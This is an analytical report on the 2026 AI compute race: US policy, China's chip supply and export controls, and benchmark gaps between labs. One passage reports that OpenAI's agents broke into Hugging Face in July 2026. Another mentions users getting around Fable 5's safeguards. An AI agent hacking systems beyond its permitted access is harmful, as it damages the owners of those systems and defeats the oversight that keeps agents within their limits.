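The government came closest to his language in November 2025, when Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission. Banyan Hill's *The Manhattan Project for AI Is Finally Here* quotes the order's call for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project." The order directs the Department of Energy to work with its national laboratories, universities and AI companies on a shared computing platform for science. The program is for using AI in research, and it doesn't put the leading AI labs under government control or pay for their largest clusters.

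Aschenbrenner thought an alarming incident, such as an AI system hacking critical infrastructure on its own, might push the government to act. Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Trump's main response was a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord, which technology executives signed on September 29. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the companies promised to work with independent auditors and to try to keep their AI tools from hacking other systems. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding."

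A few days later he created the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) reports that the force won't be a research laboratory. It has 120 days, or until about February 1, 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the role the federal government should play. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* adds that the force's charter includes finding ways to improve the response to AI incidents under existing legal powers.

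Clayton shares Aschenbrenner's view of the stakes, telling the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high." Aschenbrenner expected competition with China to bring the labs under government control, but so far Trump has treated it as a reason to leave them alone. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026) reports that he has resisted tighter regulation because a slowdown could give Chinese companies an advantage. When the Justice Department set up its own task force in November to protect American AI from spies and criminals, the attorney general said development would "continue to be powered by American innovators," according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

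The table compares the project Aschenbrenner described with the situation in late November 2026.

| Part of the forecast project | Situation in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| The government directs AGI development, through nationalization or something like defense contracting | Private companies direct it, and the main federal safety agreement is voluntary |
| The leading labs merge | They compete, though some rent chips from each other |
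| Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power | Companies and investors pay for the largest clusters |
| A few hundred researchers move to a secure site | No such site is public |

None of the four parts is in place. Late 2026, the earliest of Aschenbrenner's dates, has almost arrived, and a project by the end of 2028 would require a large change of direction. The Super Intelligence Force could recommend one in its report, as could Congress after a worse incident. Washington could be planning something in secret, but trillions of dollars and a merger of several of the world's most valuable companies would be very hard to hide.

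### How much compute China has

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were each probably using more than that. The five largest American owners (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the world total, or about 14 million H100-equivalents.

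The Chinese share had been falling, while Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that the five American companies' share rose from 63% in early 2024. These figures count chips by owner, wherever the chips are. They leave out smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch AI's newer *Geopolitics of AI* counts compute by location. It estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. The world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it has grown since then at the rate Romeo Dean forecast, it was about 39 million in late October 2026, and China's share, if still 10%, would be about 4 million.

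Adding up China's known sources of chips gives a lower estimate. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. At Dean's growth rate, the world would add about 25 million H100-equivalents that year. Even if Nvidia made all of them, Huawei would make fewer than a million, bringing Chinese companies' total to about 2 million at the end of 2026. Smaller Chinese chipmakers and imports would raise this somewhat. So China would probably have between 2 and 4 million H100-equivalents by then, roughly two to four times as many as at the end of 2025.

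Chip counts can overstate China's computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips as the government pushed data centers to use them. But Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030. The main bottleneck is still high-bandwidth memory.

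### Did China outbuild the United States?

Aschenbrenner thought China might build clusters faster than the United States because it builds power plants faster. He was right about electricity. JPMorganChase considers energy a growing advantage for China and hardware the clearest advantage for the United States. But the extra electricity hasn't given China more compute than the United States, because China doesn't have enough chips to use it.

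The largest Chinese site in Epoch AI's data is Alibaba's at Zhangbei, northwest of Beijing. Epoch AI estimated that the site's compute doubled to about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026. Colossus 1, in Memphis, had passed that level by February 2025, and Colossus 2 now has about 11 times as much compute as Zhangbei. Epoch AI has limited data on China, so it may have missed larger sites. But a Chinese site as big as Colossus 2 would need between a third and three-quarters of all the compute China probably has.

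The forecast depended on China's leaders making AGI a priority, and it isn't clear that they have. China's new five-year plan calls for self-reliance in chips and computing power, and for the use of AI throughout the economy. JPMorganChase interprets this as a bet on wide adoption of cheap, adequate models, whereas the United States is betting on the most advanced ones. In 2026 Beijing also turned away many good chips, which it probably wouldn't have done if it thought the biggest cluster would decide the race to AGI.

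China's AI companies also remain separate. In AI 2027, the Chinese government starts merging the country's AI research in mid-2026 and sends most new chips to one enormous site. There is no public sign of this. The scenario was more accurate about the distribution of compute. It gave US companies 70% of the world's compute and China 10% in August 2027, almost the same as Epoch AI's latest shares.

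The prediction that China would outbuild the United States has failed so far, mainly because of chips. Aschenbrenner had called China's ability to make enough of them a critical open question, and in 2026 it clearly could not. If Chinese factories solve the memory problem, China's spare electricity could start to matter.

### Why the H200 sales added so little

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but for a long time Nvidia could still sell weaker versions. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, while Huawei made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips. After Washington tightened the rules on one of the weaker Nvidia chips, the H20, Nvidia's official exports paused and Huawei became the country's largest source of new AI computing power.

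In December 2025 Trump decided to allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which has about the same computing power as the H100 but more memory. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Nvidia could ship at most half as many H200s to China as it sold to customers in the United States. An outside laboratory had to test the chips, and they had to pass through the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff. The US government approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

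The policy could have changed the balance of compute considerably if Nvidia had used the full allowance. But in mid-July a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that exports had so far been "minimal," according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put each company's allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

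By then Beijing was the main obstacle. It wanted companies to use Chinese chips for running models and would let them buy only limited numbers of H200s for training. In November, CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The stockpile amounts to more than half of the compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

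The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter to October 25. At $25,000 to $37,500 per chip, that would buy 64,000 to 96,000, while 600,000 would cost at least $15 billion. Perhaps Nvidia hasn't yet recorded some of the sales, or other companies bought the chips first. The figure could also be wrong, since it comes from two unnamed people.

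On November 17 Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped these shipments and no longer included them in its forecasts, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The shipments probably added no more than 100,000 H100-equivalents to the compute in mainland China, less than 10% of the stock there at the end of 2025.

Chinese demand for Nvidia chips was high. By late October a server with eight H200s cost over $900,000 in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also reportedly ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia graphics card that the export rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list price. If each card does even a third as much as an H100, the orders would add a million H100-equivalents, far more than the H200 sales did. But the orders may not all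 be filled, and ordinary graphics cards are better suited to running models than to very large training runs.

### A large gap in compute and a small one in capability

The catch-up formula from the discussion of efficiency gives a rough estimate of how far China should lag behind the United States. Suppose the United States has seven times as much compute, a Chinese developer's compute grows fourfold a year, and the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of $a = 10$ a year. The lag is then $\ln 7 / \ln 40 \approx 0.53$ years, or a little over six months. The table gives the lag for three ways of measuring the compute lead.

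| What the ratio compares | US compute for each unit in China | Expected lag if $a = 3$ | Expected lag if $a = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips located in each country | 7 | 9 months | 6 months |
| The largest known sites, November 2026 | 11 | 12 months | 8 months |
| Chips owned by the five US companies and by all Chinese ones, end of 2025 | 13 | 12 months | 8 months |

The measured lags are at or below the bottom of these ranges. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 4–7 months behind the best models in cyber skills. In October Epoch AI put the model's successor, GLM-5.3, 6–7 months behind. For general ability, the best available measure is the lag of open-weight models, since most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. That lag averaged four months in early 2026, or six by a stricter test.

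A lag of several months is therefore compatible with a large compute gap if methods improve and spread quickly. It is much harder to reconcile with the idea that a country with a tenth of its rival's compute will be years behind. But the table assumes that a Chinese developer's training compute grows fourfold a year, which favors China. DeepSeek's grew about 2.2-fold. At that rate the expected lags rise to between 8 and 16 months, longer than most of the measured ones, so something else may be helping Chinese developers keep up.

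One possible explanation is copying, because a developer that trains on the outputs of American models needs less compute than the formula assumes. The real gap may also be larger than public tests suggest. One estimate based on private tests nearly doubles it, which would make the general lag about eight months. JPMorganChase argues that the gap is narrower than benchmarks suggest, but it bases this partly on the market share and influence of Chinese models rather than their ability.

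Labs in both countries also keep some models private, which could bias the measurements in either direction. American labs have delayed or restricted their strongest models. Anthropic wrote in May that Chinese labs, too, seemed to be moving away from open models and keeping their best ones private. If so, comparing open Chinese models with closed American ones overstates China's lag.

Chinese executives still describe compute as important. Anthropic, which has a stake in the subject, quotes one at a large cloud company who called the effect of access to restricted American chips "huge, really huge." DeepSeek reportedly trained V4 on Huawei's chips, which suggests that Chinese hardware can now produce a strong model, but V4's training run was only about a fiftieth the size of Grok 4's.

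### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggled chips could put China's compute well above what counts of legally owned chips suggest, but probably not far enough to erase the US lead. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s into China in 2024, and reports suggest that tens of thousands more followed in 2025. A few hundred thousand smuggled chips would help a Chinese developer a lot, but China would need millions to close the national gap.

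Renting could matter far more. The 2026 post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. At the low end, moving the rented chips from the American total to the Chinese one reduces the ownership ratio from 13 to about 8. At the high end, Chinese companies would have almost twice as much compute as the five American owners had left. The high figure is an upper bound based on how much American cloud capacity could be available, and Chinese customers are very unlikely to rent nearly all of it. The range is so wide because cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't find out either unless it requires cloud companies to check who their customers are.

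The publicly known deals are small by comparison. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* mentions 2,300 Nvidia Blackwells in Indonesia for the Chinese company INF Tech and 15,000 for Tencent through a Japanese provider. Together they have the computing power of about 44,000 H100s. But Southeast Asia has much bigger sites. Epoch AI estimated that one in Nusajaya, Malaysia, had 280,000 H100-equivalents by January 2026, more than twice as many as Alibaba's Zhangbei site. Epoch AI doesn't name the Nusajaya site's customers.

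Until November 2026, US guidance was that renting out computing power didn't count as an export. Then the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed the rules. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop Chinese companies and others from using data centers in third countries to get around the chip restrictions. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to any data center that will give a company based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licenses, with an exception for many American companies.

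The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed earlier for large training runs, that many chips could do

$$750 \times 4 \times 10^{14} \times 90 \times 86{,}400 \approx 2.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

in 90 days. This is about 70% of the compute that went into DeepSeek-V3 and less than half a percent of Grok 4's. A Chinese developer could still rent enough for experiments or a modest model, but not for anything close to a frontier training run.

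The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies thought the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44–62 billion in 2027. Servers and networking at Stargate Abilene cost about $21,000 per H100-equivalent, so that revenue would correspond to 2–3 million H100-equivalents of new capacity in one year. Some of this capacity might have gone to customers outside China. But if even half would have gone to Chinese companies, they have been relying on foreign data centers far more than the public deals suggest, and the ratio of compute in the United States to compute in China has been a poor guide to what their developers could use.

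The rule might not last. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed Congress to give it this power. The House passed the bill, but an earlier version had stalled in the Senate. Carnegie Endowment (2026) expected such controls to depend on how well the government could enforce them and how it defined remote access. China's Ministry of Commerce has promised countermeasures.

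If the rule lasts, it will help test Anthropic's prediction that tighter controls would put American models 12–24 months ahead in 2028. Chinese models released in early 2027 will mostly have used compute from before the rule, so the effect may not show until late that year. A growing gap after that would suggest that rented chips had been keeping Chinese developers close. If the gap stays at a few months, distillation could still be the reason, unless American labs have found a way to prevent it by then.

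## Are rivals close because their compute is similar or because compute matters little?

Both explanations are partly right. A developer seems to need a lot of compute to take the lead, because only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have had the top model since March 2023. But these three have similar enough compute that better methods or luck can easily decide which of them is ahead. Developers with much less compute have also stayed closer to the leaders than one would expect if compute mattered most. The best test would be a leading developer with ten times its rivals' compute, but no developer is known to have had that advantage.

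### How close the leaders are

According to Epoch AI, 17 models took the top position on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) after GPT-4, between February 2024 and June 2026. They held it for a median of about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for 352 days, and the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

The median makes the race look more open than it was, because companies often overtook their own models. In the scores that Epoch AI used in September 2026, only nine of the 17 changes moved the lead from one company to another. Between the first change and June 9, 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, OpenAI had the top model about 80% of the time, Anthropic 15% and Google 5%. Some of the changes were also tiny. For example, Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 by 0.3 points, but GPT-4's score could easily have been off by four points.

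By mid-August 2026 Anthropic's best score was 162.5 and OpenAI's was 161.7. Moonshot was third among developers with Kimi K3, which scored 157.3, just ahead of Google with Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 157.1. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of $g$ points equals roughly

$$\frac{12g}{14} \text{ months}$$

of progress. OpenAI was therefore less than a month behind Anthropic, and Moonshot and Google were between four and five months behind.

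Anthropic's first place is uncertain. The 90% intervals for the top two models overlap almost completely, and in Epoch AI's July scores OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5. The gap to third place is more meaningful. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain roughly corresponded to a model completing tasks twice as long.

The top ten models were about as close together in August 2026 as they had been in late 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the top ten in late 2025 were within 0.2 units of each other, on a scale where the frontier advanced by 0.55 units a year. That gap is a little over four months of progress. In August 2026, the top ten were within five months of each other.

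Later figures are less complete. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 the same score, 53, on its own index. By mid-November the best ECI score had reached 173, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*. This is about five points above the September trend. One company may have pulled ahead, or several may have advanced together.

### What benchmark ceilings and release dates do to the gaps

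Benchmarks stop distinguishing between models when scores get close to 100%. By November 2026 the best model had scored 97% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 100% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. On the ECI's S-shaped curves, the slope at a score $s$ is proportional to $s(1-s)$, which is 0.25 at 50% and only 0.029 at 97%. A difference in ability that separates two models by nine percentage points in the middle of the scale separates them by about one near the top.

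The ECI partly avoids this by combining many benchmarks, but it then depends more on the newest and hardest ones. "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" warns that its method probably overestimates how hard these benchmarks are, because few models have done well on them yet.

A tie on a general index can also hide large differences on particular kinds of work. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8% of attempts, GPT-6 Astra 4.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 3.2%. Anthropic's models took the top three places. This is a company's own benchmark in one field, so it doesn't show that Anthropic was far ahead in general. But "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" had earlier found similar specialization: Claude models did better than expected on a coding test and worse on one that used images. Models with equal scores can also differ in cost. Artificial Analysis found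 that Astra matched Fable 5.1 at $3.26 per task, compared with $7.63 for Fable.

Release dates also distort the comparison, because each developer's score rises in jumps. On November 17, 2025, Google was 4.5 points, or almost four months, behind OpenAI. The next day it released Gemini 3 Pro and moved 2.8 points ahead. OpenAI took the lead back about three weeks later. Claude Opus 4.5, also from November 2025, ranked second of 148 models when it came out and 61st of 240 a year later.

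In August 2026, Google's best score came from a model in its smaller Flash line, and it hadn't released a new Pro model since February. A comparison made just after it released its next large model might have put it much closer to first place.

### Why a strong cause can look weak among similar developers

Compute might largely determine who can build a frontier model and still be a poor guide to which frontier model is best. Similarly, height helps a lot in basketball, but it doesn't predict well which professional player will score the most points, because nearly all of them are tall.

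The regression by Mertens and colleagues gives a rough idea of the numbers. In their main sample, ten times as much training compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer. If a model scores 80%, doubling its compute gives log-odds of

$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} + 0.79 \times \log_{10} 2 \approx 1.39 + 0.24 \approx 1.62$$

or a score of about 83.5%. With a hundredth of the compute, the log-odds fall by 1.58 and the score drops to about 45%. Among the larger models from major developers, the coefficient is only 0.47, so compute makes less difference.

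| Compute compared with a model that scores 80% | Score if the coefficient is 0.79 | Score if it is 0.47 |
|---|---|---|
| One-hundredth | 45% | 61% |
| One-tenth | 64% | 71% |
| Half | 76% | 78% |
| Double | 83.5% | 82% |
| Ten times | 90% | 86% |

Differences between models from the same developer can outweigh a doubling of compute. The 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues found between the 90th and 10th percentiles corresponds to $0.79 \times \log_{10} 41 \approx 1.27$ in log-odds, more than five times the effect of a doubling.

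Suppose these differences follow a bell curve, which would give them a standard deviation of about 0.5. If one developer has $R$ times another's compute and both are otherwise equally efficient, the chance that it has the better model is

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{0.79\log_{10} R}{0.5\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. OpenAI had about 1.5 times Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025, and an advantage of that size gives a 58% chance, not much better than a coin toss. A twofold advantage gives 63%, a tenfold one 87% and a hundredfold one 99%. With the lower coefficient and the same spread, the tenfold figure falls to about 75%.

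These percentages are only illustrative. The regression covers single training runs of non-reasoning models, whereas a developer uses its fleet for many purposes. Developers also release several models a year, so the quality of their best one depends less on luck than a single model's would.

The same reasoning shows why correlations among leaders are a poor test. If $\beta$ is the effect of compute, $s$ is the standard deviation of compute on a logarithmic scale and $e$ is the standard deviation of everything else, the expected correlation between compute and quality is

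$$r = \frac{\beta s}{\sqrt{\beta^2 s^2 + e^2}}$$

With $\beta = 0.79$ and $e = 0.5$, the correlation would be about 0.83 across a range of compute as wide as the study's. Across the five American fleets of late 2025, it would be only about 0.25, even though compute matters equally in both cases.

The observed rank correlation for the end of 2025 was much higher, at 0.9, but comparing the same fleets with Epoch AI's scores for August 2026 gives 0.6.

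### Developers that fell behind or caught up

The two explanations make different predictions about developers whose compute was far from the leaders' or changed a lot. The table shows how many ECI points each developer's best model trailed the best model overall by, based on Epoch AI's September 2026 scores.

| Developer | End of July 2024 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Mid-August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
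| OpenAI | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 8.4 | 5.1 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.8 | 7.5 | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 1.0 | 13.7 | 22.0 | 7.3 |
| xAI | – | 11.9 | 8.2 | 6.3 |
| Mistral | 2.5 | 13.9 | 19.7 | 20.0 |
| DeepSeek | 5.4 | 9.6 | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| Moonshot | – | – | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Meta and Mistral were both within three points of the best model in July 2024 and about 20 points behind by the end of 2025. Meta then recovered most of the lost ground within months, while Mistral was still 20 points behind in August 2026, a lag of about 17 months. Epoch AI hasn't estimated how much compute Mistral has, but it believes that Meta was one of the five developers with the most compute and that Mistral wasn't.

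Meta's recovery fits the idea that compute lets a developer recover from mistakes, though its new staff may have helped as much. The recovery now looks slightly weaker because Epoch AI lowered the first Muse Spark model's score from 154.6 in July to 152.6 in September.

DeepSeek is the main problem for the similar-compute explanation. It narrowed its gap despite being outside the top five in compute, so being outside the top five may not explain Mistral's troubles. Moonshot's best model placed it third among developers in August 2026, slightly ahead of Google. If ten times as much compute produces a year of progress, as Aschenbrenner's rates imply, developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute should be about 14 points behind. DeepSeek and Moonshot were five to seven points behind. Distillation and compute rented abroad may explain part of the difference.

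Anthropic's rise is less informative than it looks. Its fleet grew faster than OpenAI's in 2025, but only from 54% of the size of OpenAI's to 68%. At 14 points per tenfold increase in compute, this change would be worth

$$14 \times \log_{10}\frac{0.68}{0.54} \approx 1.4 \text{ points}$$

Anthropic gained 3.3 points on OpenAI that year. The rest could come from its first reasoning models, which it didn't have at the end of 2024. The cloud deals of April 2026 and the Colossus lease of May probably came too late to contribute much to Fable 5, which was released in June.

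xAI moved in the opposite direction. Its fleet shrank from 53% to 35% of the size of OpenAI's during 2025, which should have cost it about 2.5 points, but it ended the year 3.7 points closer. Neither case is strong evidence, since effects this small are hard to separate from the uncertainty in the scores.

The leaders' training runs differed in compute much more than their fleets did. Grok 4 took an estimated 7.6 times as much compute to train as GPT-5 and scored about three points lower. So if similar compute explains why the leaders are close, the compute that matters must be mainly what they use for research as a whole, including experiments, rather than for the final run. That explanation is reasonable, but it gives less support to the idea that the largest training cluster wins.

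Access to chips doesn't guarantee that a company will have a top model. Nvidia designs most of the world's leading AI chips, yet its Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June 2026, scored 143.1, more than 18 points below the best model of the time. But Nvidia sells most of its chips, so the score partly reflects its priorities and is almost no evidence of what it could achieve by using them itself.

### Suppliers, staff and published methods

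The race is close partly because rivals have access to similar compute. OpenAI and Anthropic both rent most of their chips from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. These suppliers can earn money from both, so a developer with enough revenue or investment can usually get the newest chips at about the same time as its competitors.

Google rents out many of its TPU chips, which helps Anthropic, a customer and direct competitor, keep up. Broadcom, which supplies the chips to Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. They had the computing power of about two million H100s, more than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025. Google could keep more of these chips for DeepMind, so the developers' compute is similar partly because of business decisions that could change.

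Rivals also stay close because methods spread between them. When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, it was 7.5 points ahead of the best model from any other developer. That lead equals about six months of progress at the later rate, but Google overtook o1 after 98 days. DeepSeek's R1 came within three points of o1 in about five weeks, with far less compute. Rivals needed only to learn that this kind of reasoning training worked and how to do it, and DeepSeek published its own method.

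Better methods speed up the whole field a lot, but once everyone can use them, they have less effect on who is ahead. Mertens and colleagues find that the 7.5-fold gain in efficiency across the field explains only 3–10% of the differences in score between models, while differences between companies explain 14–34%.

Researchers who change jobs also take methods with them, including practical knowledge that isn't in any paper. Thinking Machines, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2025, is a partial test of how far this can take a company. The better of its two July 2026 models, Inkling-Small, scored 150.2, about the same as GPT-5 eleven months earlier. That is impressive for such a young company, but the gap suggests that hiring experienced people isn't enough to reach the frontier quickly. The larger Inkling model scored slightly lower, another sign of how much models from one developer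 can vary.

### Releases that developers delayed or withheld

Public rankings can make rivals look closer than they are if the leader keeps its best model private. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public but restricted access to Mythos 5, which it described as the world's strongest model for cybersecurity. Epoch AI's July data listed an early version of the older Mythos Preview but gave it no score.

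The bias may be small in this case. *GPT-5.6 arrives, but only for approved partners* describes Fable 5 as a version of Mythos with safeguards, so the two might do about equally well on ordinary tests. But Towards AI's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline* reports that Anthropic blocked some requests or passed them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. If a benchmark triggered these safeguards, its score would partly reflect blocked requests or Opus 4.8's answers.

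The US government also affected the timing when it took Fable 5 offline soon after its launch because of a dispute over how easily users could get around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the later restoration of access. The ECI dates a model from its release, so Fable 5 counted as the leader even while customers couldn't use it.

OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to approved partners, at the government's demand. Epoch AI lists July 9 as the release date. The delay probably didn't affect the lead on the ECI, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1, slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI had released in April.

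Delays in releasing models could matter more in future. A developer can use an unreleased model for its own research, and rivals can't distill it. Holding a model back could therefore extend a developer's lead while making it look smaller to the public. But if all the leading developers held back their best models for about the same time, the gaps between their public models would still be a fair guide to the real ones.

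### What would separate the two explanations

The ideal experiment would give one developer about ten times its rivals' compute for a reason unrelated to the quality of its models. The advantage would need to last long enough for the developer to train a new generation of models and for the rivals to learn its methods. If the rivals were still a year or more behind after that, the result would support the view that rivals are close because their compute is similar, while catching up within months would count against it.

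GPT-4 comes closest to showing that more compute gives a developer the lead. OpenAI trained it with about 25 times as much compute as Meta used for Llama 2 70B, which was released four months later, and GPT-4 led for almost a year. But OpenAI had also started early, and GPT-4 had finished training seven months before its release. Without estimates of how much compute other developers had in 2023, nobody can tell how much of the lead came from compute rather than the head start.

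The American chip controls on China are a better test because the developers did not choose them. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. The average lag is shorter than Aschenbrenner's rates would suggest for a compute gap of seven to 13 times, but too long to dismiss compute as unimportant. Rented chips and distillation make the result hard to interpret. The November 2026 rule on remote access could provide a cleaner test if the government enforces it, because it should reduce Chinese developers' compute without directly changing their methods.

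Ordinary purchases are unlikely to create a tenfold compute gap among the American leaders. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom would ship TPUs equivalent to about 8 million H100s in a year. If Google had added all of these to DeepMind's late-2025 fleet while OpenAI's fleet tripled, DeepMind would have had 9.6 million H100-equivalents and OpenAI 5.2 million, less than a twofold difference. A tenfold lead would more likely come from a merger, a government project that pools several companies' chips, or a rival losing its main suppliers.
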